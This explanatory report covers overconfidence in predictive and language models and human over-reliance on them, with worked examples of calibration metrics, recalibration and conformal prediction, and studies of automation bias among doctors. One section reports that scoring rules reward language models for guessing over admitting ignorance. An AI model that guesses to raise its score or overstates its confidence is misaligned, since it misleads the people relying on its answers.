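# Overconfidence in machine-learning results and how regulators can check them with rich, broad datasets

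## Predictive models, the people who rely on them and the people who check them

A predictive model is a procedure, fitted to past data, that turns information about a case into an estimate, a score or an answer. Banks use these models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals use them to estimate whether a tumour is malignant, and public agencies use them to choose which claims or tax returns to examine more closely. Machine-learning methods fit the models by computer, often with far more variables than an analyst could weigh by hand. The language models behind chatbots also count as predictive models when someone uses their answers to make a decision.

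Overconfidence in machine-learning results can mean that a model assigns higher probabilities to its answers than its record justifies, or that people rely on its output more than the evidence warrants. To detect either problem, a regulator needs to compare the model's predictions with known outcomes in a large and varied set of cases.

### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will default. It starts with records of past loans that show each borrower's income, debts and missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid. A fitting algorithm then searches for the numbers inside the model that bring its estimates as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, those numbers are weights. The model multiplies each piece of information by its weight, adds the results to get a sum *z*, and converts *z*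 into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A neural network has many more weights and combines the information in layers, but it is fitted on the same principle.

*A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) distinguishes between the parameters that an algorithm derives from the data and the "meta-parameters" that an analyst selects, such as how complicated the model may become. The analyst usually tries several variants and keeps the best performer. A model with enough weights can reproduce chance patterns among the particular borrowers in its data. Likewise, an analyst who compares fifty variants will probably find one that did well by luck. Performance measured on the data used to fit or select the model is therefore too high.

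Modelers use held-out data to test a model on cases that played no part in fitting it or in choosing the variant. If performance drops sharply on these cases, the model is overfit, meaning that it has captured patterns that do not exist outside the data used to build it. This separation is easy to spoil. According to Camacho, it is a widespread practice to pick the most promising variables using the whole dataset and only then split off the test cases, which by that point have already influenced the model. Even a clean split provides only internal validation, since the test cases come from the same source as the rest. External validation, which uses data from other places, times or populations, is a harder test.

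A new applicant now gets a score, say a 12% chance of default. To act on it, the bank needs a threshold above which it refuses the loan or takes a second look. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should depend on how harmful each of the two possible errors would be, not on a search for the best statistic. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Competent people can disagree widely about the threshold even when they agree about the model. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5%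 (nineteen unnecessary operations per malignant tumour) to 40% (three for every two).

### Developer, decision-maker and supervisor

The developer builds the model and usually runs the first tests. The decision-maker, who may be a loan officer, a doctor, a civil servant or an institution, acts on the model's output. The supervisor, or regulator, is a public authority that checks whether firms or agencies use models soundly.

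Banks often build the models they rely on, but not always. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, notes that a bank that buys a model may never receive the underlying code, data or methodology. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get things changed. This role is easily confused with a supervisor's, but these experts answer to the bank. A supervisor works from outside the bank and, unless it obtains its own data, sees mostly what the bank and its vendors choose to measure.

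The same guidance warns that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it. This applies well beyond banks. Checking the model is therefore only part of the supervisor's job, though it is the easiest part to quantify.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A hypothetical loan model scores 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 will default. At the bank's threshold, it flags 1,000 applicants, and 300 of them default.

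| | Default | Repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the model classifies correctly, 300 plus 8,800 out of 10,000, or 91%. Sensitivity is the share of defaulters it flags, 300 out of 500, or 60%. Specificity is the share of reliable borrowers it does not flag, 8,800 out of 9,500, or about 93%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged applicants who default, 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

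A rule that flags nobody is useless, yet it is more accurate than the model. It is right about all 9,500 people who repay and wrong about the 500 who do not, so its accuracy is 95%, compared with the model's 91%. The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. Camacho simulated a classifier on sets of 1,000 cases in which only 1% were positive. It made between 112 and 135 errors per set, while flagging no cases would have produced about ten. When he counted each missed case as heavily as 100 false alarms, the classifier did better than flagging no cases.

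The loan model can be useful in the same way. Compared with flagging nobody, it catches 300 defaulters but wrongly flags 700 other borrowers. If the bank refuses everyone flagged, the model saves money when a default costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a wrongly refused loan, which is surely true for most lenders. The accuracy figure doesn't take these costs into account.

Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who will default, matters most to someone looking at a flag. It is easily confused with sensitivity, which is the share of future defaulters, whom nobody can identify yet, that the model flags. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is, as *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, points out. If the loan model were used in a population where only 1% default, with the same sensitivity and specificity,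 it would flag 60 defaulters and about 730 people who would have repaid. Its positive predictive value would fall from 30% to under 8%.

A real case shows how little we can learn from accuracy alone. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 (72%) had cancer. It caught 95% of the malignant tumours and missed 20, even though its accuracy was 79%, well below the loan model's 91%.

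The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores rank people, so unlike the measures above, it does not change when the threshold moves. In the loan example, there are 4.75 million possible pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repays. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the defaulter has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC in this example could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.97, because the table above does not show how the scores are distributed within the flagged and unflagged groups.

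AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are right. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the test, but 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would make a woman at very high risk appear safe, yet leave the AUROC unchanged. Discrimination (how well a model ranks cases) and calibration (how closely its probabilities match observed frequencies) therefore need separate checks.

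### Overconfidence in the model, over-trust in the person

Model overconfidence is a property of the model's output. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measure it with the standard formula from psychology, average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. Across the eleven language models they tested, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so overconfidence was nine percentage points.

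Over-trust occurs when a person or institution relies on a model's result more than the evidence for it supports. This definition describes behaviour, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. In experiments, over-trust usually shows up as people accepting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, as under-reliance. A remedy for one error can easily produce the other.

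Overconfidence in a model and over-trust by its users can each occur without the other. Suppose the loan model gives its flagged applicants a 30% chance of default. Since 30% of them do default, the model is not overconfident about them, but a loan officer who treats each one as a probable defaulter still over-trusts it. If the model instead gave the same applicants a 60% chance, it would be badly overconfident, but a bank that had checked its own records and read every 60% as 30% would not over-trust it.

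*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) describes an experiment in which people over-trusted an overconfident AI at first, but much less after repeated feedback. The 200 participants watched a short animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was more numerous and its confidence in that answer. They had to judge whether the AI was right. The colours were in fact equally numerous, so the confidence score was the only useful clue, and the AI was right exactly half the time. One group saw an overconfident version, whose stated confidence averaged a little under 70%. With feedback after each of the fifty rounds, this group went from accepting 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds to 19% in the last ten, although the AI remained just as overconfident.

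Another group saw a version whose average confidence matched its accuracy. In the early rounds, these participants still judged it correct about 60% of the time, although its true rate was 50%. Li and Steyvers estimate from choices across the whole experiment that people began with some over-trust, expecting an AI that reports 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time.

This may not carry over well to real work, because the participants learned within seconds whether the AI had been right, while a loan officer may wait years. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that is closer to that situation because participants got no feedback. They identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When its average reported confidence was 80% instead of 70%, the misuse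 rate, a measure of how often people adopted its wrong advice, rose from 28% to 41%. Only about a quarter of participants noticed the overconfidence. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the overconfidence and gave them feedback during practice. Misuse fell to 32%, but people also rejected more of the AI's correct advice, and their final answers improved no more than before. The two problems are distinct, but the first makes the second worse, and a warning does not seem to be enough to undo the damage.

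### Why language models are harder to check

The loan model is a classifier, which means it gives a score to each of a fixed set of outcomes and chooses among them. The fixed set makes counting easy, but the scores need careful interpretation. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a classifier that reads handwritten digits. Even if the image shows a squashed bug, the classifier must divide its scores among the ten digits because it has no "none of the above" output.

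A language model can answer the same question correctly in many different ways. Rudner and Toner give the example of the capital of France, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally good answers. With a medical summary or a legal analysis, someone has to decide what counts as right before anyone can compute accuracy, and reasonable graders may differ. Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty, but they test something other than what most users ask for.

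A language model computes probabilities for each piece of text, but most commercial systems do not reveal them, so testers ask the model how sure it is. Its answer is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

A language model's stated confidence probably reflects some evaluation of its answer, but it may not reflect that evaluation well. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found a confidence signal that forms just after the answer, before the model reaches the point where it must give a rating. When they transplanted the signal from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one,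 the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three smaller open models and found internal signals that tracked accuracy, but the stated confidence was almost unrelated to them.

Outsiders cannot repeat such experiments on a closed commercial model, and the wording of the request may affect the confidence that such a model reports. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models four-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place on a particular day. Their scale labelled 25% as a blind guess. On the unanswerable questions, the stronger models tended to report 25% even though they picked the right option far more often than that. They may have been repeating the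 label for "I don't know" instead of estimating their chance of being right.

Most users of a language model never see a probability and judge its answers by the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found, in experiments with older models including GPT-3.5, that longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A supervisor who examines a language model therefore has to test the text that users read as well as any probability that comes with it. US bank regulators have not yet set out how to do this. Their 2026 guidance excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

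## When a model's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy

Average confidence minus accuracy is a quick measure of a model's overconfidence, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, 600 with a stated confidence of 95% and 400 with a stated confidence of 70%. It gets 510 (85%) of the first group right and 320 (80%) of the second. Its average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 83%, so it appears overconfident by only two percentage points. But it is overconfident by ten points in the first group and underconfident by ten points in the second.

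### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* turns out to be right. Exact values of *p* rarely repeat often enough to check this directly, so testers sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

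ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin *m* and n is the total. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.80 − 0.70| = 0.10. Overconfidence is the same weighted sum without the absolute values, 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.85) + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.02.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all 1,000 answers into one bin would lower the ECE from 0.10 to 0.02. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CALIBER* that a model has an ECE of zero if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. If the model in the example had stated 83% every time, it would have looked perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to double-check.

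The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *c*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − c_i)²

A lower score is better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, while a right one adds only 0.0025. The model in the example scores 0.1505. With the correct confidences of 85% and 80%, it would score 0.1405, slightly better than the 0.1411 it would score with 83% for every answer. The difference is small because the two groups of answers are almost equally reliable.

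As with ADNEX, good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to 500 answers, of which 450 (90%) are right, and 90% confidence to another 500, of which only 100 (20%) are right. Its AUROC is 0.85 if ties count as half, so checking the lower-confidence answers first would find errors efficiently. But its average confidence is 94.5%, while its accuracy is 55%.

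### Why training produces too much confidence

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, which for each case is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 at 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%, so it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer. A large neural network can learn to classify nearly every training case correctly. The fitting algorithm can then keep reducing the loss just by enlarging the weights that separate the answers, which makes the probabilities more extreme. This adds little loss from confident errors because the network makes almost no errors on the training data. On new cases it makes more mistakes, but with much the same confidence. Rudner and Toner note that log loss discourages confident errors on the training data to some extent but does not necessarily produce calibrated probabilities.

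Log loss works better when a model can't memorise the answers. Suppose a language model cannot tell 100 questions apart, and the answer is A for 70 of them and B for 30. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, which is the calibrated value.

Reward-based training, which developers use to improve a language model after it has learned to predict text, has a different effect. If the model gets one point for each right answer and picks A with probability *q*, its expected score per question is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This score is highest when *q* is 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though A is right only 70% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this contrast to explain why common reward-based algorithms, such as GRPO, produce poorer calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also describes overconfidence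 as a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for being correct.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Base versions have only learned to predict text, while instruction-tuned versions have had further training to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format, as ordinary users do, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. Instruction tuning usually combines imitation of example answers with reward-based training, and these results do not separate the effects of the two.

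*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares models trained with GRPO, a reward-based method, with models trained on the correct decisions alone. The GRPO models were about 3% more accurate on average, but most of their confidence values stayed close to 100%, as they had been before that training. Training on correct decisions gave more reliable confidence values. In this case, reward-based training seems to have left existing overconfidence in place rather than caused it.

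Developers can also reward calibration. Finlay and colleagues had models state their confidence and added a reward that shrinks as the squared difference between that confidence and the result grows. If a type of answer is right 70% of the time, this reward is highest on average when the stated confidence is 70%. The researchers kept the reward for correct answers because otherwise a model could get a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

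Before reasoning, the models in this study estimate how often they would solve the question, and afterwards they estimate whether the answer they gave is right. On a set of mathematics problems, using both estimates cut a 7-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single estimate, and the model's accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. So overconfidence probably comes mostly from what developers reward.

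Even a calibrated model can become overconfident when conditions change. Suppose a lender's model gives a group of borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, and in normal years 90% of them do. In a recession only 80% might repay, but if their recorded incomes and debts look the same, the model will still output 90%. Rudner and Toner describe a similar risk for a model that reads medical scans when it is given images from another hospital's equipment. No mathematical result guarantees that a model will stay calibrated after such a change.

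### Harder questions, similar confidence

Models' stated confidence also tends to fall less than their accuracy as questions get harder. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on six sets of questions, ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Overall, they averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the results. The table gives the average for each set, with every model counted equally.

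| Question set | Task | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 69% | 52% |

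On the two easiest sets, every model except the smallest was underconfident. Overconfidence was largest on the logic puzzles, though not every model was overconfident on them. GPT-4o and GPT-o3 had similar average confidence on the puzzles, 86% and 82%, but GPT-4o got 36% right and GPT-o3 got 97% right. Only 86 puzzles remained after data cleaning, so these percentages are less certain than those for the larger sets.

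Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US Social Security life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

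Reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the chat models, and their stated confidence followed the true probability far more closely. Some of them may have memorised the life tables, since about 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained strong signs of specific table values. But the responses with no such signs still showed overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

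People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does, which makes it too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. A single overconfidence figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. Weighting the six sets in the table equally gives a gap of seven percentage points instead of nine, and a test of only SciQ and SAT-EN would have made the same models look underconfident.

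These models date from 2024 and 2025, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) found large gaps between confidence and accuracy in some newer ones too. The models had to match three short handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but averaged 67% confidence. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence and was right 23% of the time, no better than guessing. Five of the six models were no more likely to be right when they were more confident. The study used only three texts, all chosen because their style was misleading about the writer's age, so it gives little idea of how common such errors are.

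### More confidence in their own answers

The source of an answer also affects the confidence a model assigns to it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same question and answer in two versions, one with the answer as the model's own reply and one with it in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own reply, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a verbal scale. The gaps for GPT-5.2, a commercial model, were 11 and 22 points.

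This is surprising because chatbots tend to agree with users, which would produce the opposite result. The models had not chosen the answers; the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn. An answer's position in the conversation was therefore enough to raise the models' confidence in it.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own replies, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared in the user's message, it ranged from 135% to 243%. Presenting a model's answer as someone else's therefore reduces overconfidence, but much of it remains.

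The same effect may have inflated some of the confidence scores on HaluEval, because the prompt told models that they had given the supplied answer earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers 96% confidence on average, although only 52% were right. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-o3 received the same prompt and averaged 54% confidence.

### Guessing when the answer is not known

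A chatbot that never states a probability still signals confidence when it answers instead of admitting that it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, measures this with what the testing firm calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model gets wrong divided by the number it either gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, gets 118 wrong and declines the other 82. Its hallucination rate is 118 out of 200, or 59%, but only 118 of the 918 answers it gives, or 13%, are wrong.

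Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate on the firm's list is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, is next at 8%. A model that knows little can still get a low rate if it declines to answer often enough. Rates can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed the easiest questions, so the September and November figures are not directly comparable.

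Models guess partly because of how they learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the usual objective for learning to predict text would lead to some errors even if the text contained none. The way tests are scored adds to the problem, as Artificial Analysis (2025) has argued. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages −0.8 points, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

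### Correcting the probabilities

Developers can correct a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, works on the raw scores *z* that a classifier computes for each possible answer. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T)

The temperature, *T*, is normally 1. Without changing the rest of the model, the developer finds the value of *T* that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases with known outcomes. The model then uses that value for every new case. If the model was overconfident, *T* will usually be above 1, which pulls the probabilities closer together. With two options that score 4 and 1, raising *T* from 1 to 2 lowers the leading option's probability from 95% to 82%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

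A single temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. If the 1,000 questions at the start of this section each had two options, a temperature of 1.7 would lower the model's confidence in the 95% answers to 85%, which matches their accuracy. But it would also lower its confidence in the 70% answers to 62%, even though 80% of them are right.

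Isotonic regression can correct both groups. It sorts the held-out cases by stated confidence and replaces each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right. Where that share would fall as confidence rises, it merges neighbouring levels. In the example, 95% becomes 85% and 70% becomes 80%.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, apply isotonic regression without an answer key. They generate two answers to each question and use agreement between them in place of correctness. Calibration improved substantially across nine reasoning models and five tasks. However, their mathematical guarantee concerns the chance that a second answer agrees with the first, and a model can make the same mistake twice. Halving the guarantee's bound on the error also takes more than 64 times as many questions.

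Conformal prediction puts a range around each of a model's estimates without changing the estimates. For example, a bank whose model estimates house prices might want ranges that contain the actual sale price 95% of the time.

1. The bank sets aside 99 past sales that played no part in fitting the model.
2. For each sale, it calculates the difference between the estimate and the actual price, ignoring the sign.
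3. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.95, which is the 95th. Say this error is £30,000.
4. If the model values a new house at £300,000, the bank reports a range of £270,000 to £330,000.

If the new house comes from the same market as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and when it is, the range contains the sale price. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the ranges will be wide. For a classifier, the error can be one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and the method produces a list of plausible labels instead of a range.

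All these corrections assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. Even when they do, temperature scaling doesn't guarantee calibration, and after a shift the chosen *T* may be wrong. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee after a shift because the new error is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the held-out errors. If the housing market became volatile and every error doubled, the £30,000 range would cover only houses whose error would previously have been under £15,000. If that was true of 70% of houses, the 95% range would contain the sale price only 70% of the time.

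Rudner and Toner warn that it is often impossible to detect when this assumption fails, and that it would fail in every example they give of situations where models tend to go wrong. They also describe ensembles, in which developers train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This often works well in practice, but if the models all make the same mistake, their agreement would look like confidence. Recalibrating on recent cases is safer, but only where outcomes are known quickly.

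### Errors that cancel out between groups

Good calibration on average can hide serious errors in subgroups. Suppose a loan model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 20% chance of default, and 200 of them default, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. If half the applicants are self-employed and 30% of them default, compared with 10% of the employees, the prediction is still off by ten points for each group. Neither ECE nor overconfidence would show this, because all 1,000 applicants are in the same bin. An average also hid large differences in Michael and colleagues' study, where DeepSeek-V3's overconfidence averaged about five points across the six question sets but ranged from 29 points on the logic puzzles to minus 22 on reading comprehension.

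How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A bank setting aside money for losses on all 1,000 equal-sized loans needs only the total, which the model gets right. A loan officer deciding on individual applicants needs probabilities that are accurate for applicants like each one.

The usual remedy is to measure calibration separately in each important group and, if necessary, recalibrate within it. With conformal prediction, the bank can likewise calculate a separate range for each type of house, and the 95% guarantee then applies to each type, as long as that type's market has not changed. But each group needs enough cases of its own. With fewer than 19 held-out sales of a given type, the method cannot produce a finite 95% range. Checking calibration takes far more cases. If a model is right 80% of the time in a group, 50 cases estimate its accuracy only to within about 11 percentage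 points either way, while 1,600 cases narrow that margin to about two.

No dataset is large enough to check every possible group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so even 10,000 cases would leave fewer than ten per combination on average. Someone has to choose which groups to check, and a model can pass all of those checks while being badly wrong about a group that nobody checked.

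## When people trust a model's result more than the evidence warrants

If a model is right 95% of the time and nothing in the case contradicts its answer, accepting that answer is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. One accepted error therefore doesn't prove over-trust, so researchers compare how often people accept right advice and wrong advice across many decisions.

### Measuring reliance

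In the most informative experiments, people answer a question alone, see the model's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. Two rates describe what they do:

uptake of right advice = switched to the model's answer / (person wrong at first, model right)

resistance to wrong advice = kept their own answer / (person right at first, model wrong)

Someone who accepts all of a model's results scores 100% on uptake and 0% on resistance, while someone who ignores the model scores the reverse. Ideally, both rates would be close to 100%. Low resistance is the sign of over-trust.

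Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often 46 physicians in dermatology changed their answers when a model correctly or wrongly contradicted them. Each physician answered 16 questions alone and then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. When the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, physicians switched in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35.4%). Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

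### Automation bias, selective adherence and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls the resulting mistakes commission errors and omission errors. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag suspicious claims. A caseworker who stops a payment because of a flag, although the file contains proof of eligibility, makes a commission error. A caseworker who approves an obviously false claim because the model did not flag it makes an omission error. An auditor who checks only flagged claims will not find the omission errors.

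Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior view. A caseworker might act on flags against claimants from a group she already distrusts and dismiss the rest. If she accepts half of all flags, she could appear suitably sceptical. Someone would detect the bias only by comparing how often she accepts equally well-founded flags against each group.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the person. People also discount advice from other people, so rejecting an algorithm's advice is not enough to show algorithm aversion. A proper test gives two groups the same advice, but tells one group that it came from a human and the other that it came from an algorithm.

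*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. So at least some of what researchers call automation bias is probably deference to advice in general. That hardly reduces the danger, since one model can give the same wrong advice to thousands of people.

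### The mammography experiment of 2023

The best-known measurement of automation bias with AI is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

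| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even very experienced ones got more than half their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made an image seem more suspicious than it was, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

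These figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. If novices working alone would have rated half of the images correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and right suggestions accounted for the rest of the gap. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the result. Those conditions could distort the result in either direction. Radiologists may take less care when nothing is at stake, but they also have less reason to look for errors when a system rarely makes them.

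In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The additional misses are omission errors, and they suggest that people treat the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong.

There is also evidence from ordinary practice that predates the current generation of AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians accepted wrong results much less often than in the mammography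 experiment, but this study involved real patients.

### Faulty advice from language models

A language model gives reasons for its answers, which may make wrong advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

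For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because the score averages all six cases, the loss in the three cases with errors was about 28 points if the errors affected only those cases.

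Over-trust is harder to measure when advice arrives during a conversation, because the doctor never records a first answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a good way around this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctor could see them in only some of the consultations.

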